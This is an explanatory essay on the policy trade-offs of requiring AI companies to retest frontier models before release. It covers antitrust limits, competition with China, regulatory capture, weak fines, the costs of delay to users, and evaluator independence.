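**Competition law.** American law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade, which might rule out a promise between OpenAI and Anthropic not to launch before a certain date. Wanting to improve safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Companies would face less legal risk if they agreed only on how to test, such as how many clean runs a retest needs, and each set its own launch dates. A law requiring retests would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

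**Rivals abroad.** American companies and officials fear that China would take the lead if only the US slowed down, Axios reports. This worry applies more to a long halt than to a retest. If the best downloadable models are about four months behind the leading ones, as Epoch AI estimates, a two-week retest would use up about an eighth of that lead. Several delays could use up much more if each one also held back the next model. A company can limit the loss by continuing research while testers examine the model it plans to release, although that research may carry risks too.

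**Safety rules can favour large companies.** A compulsory audit costing $5 million would take 10% of the revenue of a company with $50 million in sales, but only 0.01% for a company with $50 billion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied to such critics that industries usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public. If he is right, a secret deal is less likely, but openly written rules can still favour large companies. Legislators can exempt small developers. California, for example, reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The exemption should end if a small company builds a model as dangerous as the leaders' models.

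A company can produce every document a law requires and still run a poor retest. Small penalties make this more likely. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter a company that could save $100 million by skipping a two-week retest. Rules are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone if they concern facts outsiders can check, such as the date testers received the final version. Inspectors could also rerun a few of the tests.

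Delaying a model can keep it from doctors who could use it or companies it would help to repair security holes. Suppose its users would gain $60 million a week that they could not get from any other model. A two-week retest would cost them $120 million, which would be justified if it prevented $200 million of expected harm. Another two weeks would not be worthwhile if they prevented only $50 million of expected harm. These losses are a good reason not to make every model wait for the same long period, but a much weaker reason to refuse extra time after a failed test. A company can also give early access to the users who need the model most while testing continues. A regulator that approved models would need enough staff to avoid rushing its reviews, as drug reviewers have sometimes done near their deadlines.

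**Evaluators can depend on the developers they assess.** Koivula and Tlaie compare AI evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing the company and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Some evaluators avoid this conflict of interest. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still relies on developers for access to their models, which companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have let it use for free.

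Donations can also create conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes close ties between evaluators, former AI company employees and charities linked to people with money in the industry. These ties do not prove that any test was biased, and former employees often know where to look for faults. A public fund or a levy on developers could pay evaluators without letting a company choose its own. For retests, a legal right to access the repaired model would matter more than the source of the money, because even a well-funded, independent evaluator cannot test a model it does not have.
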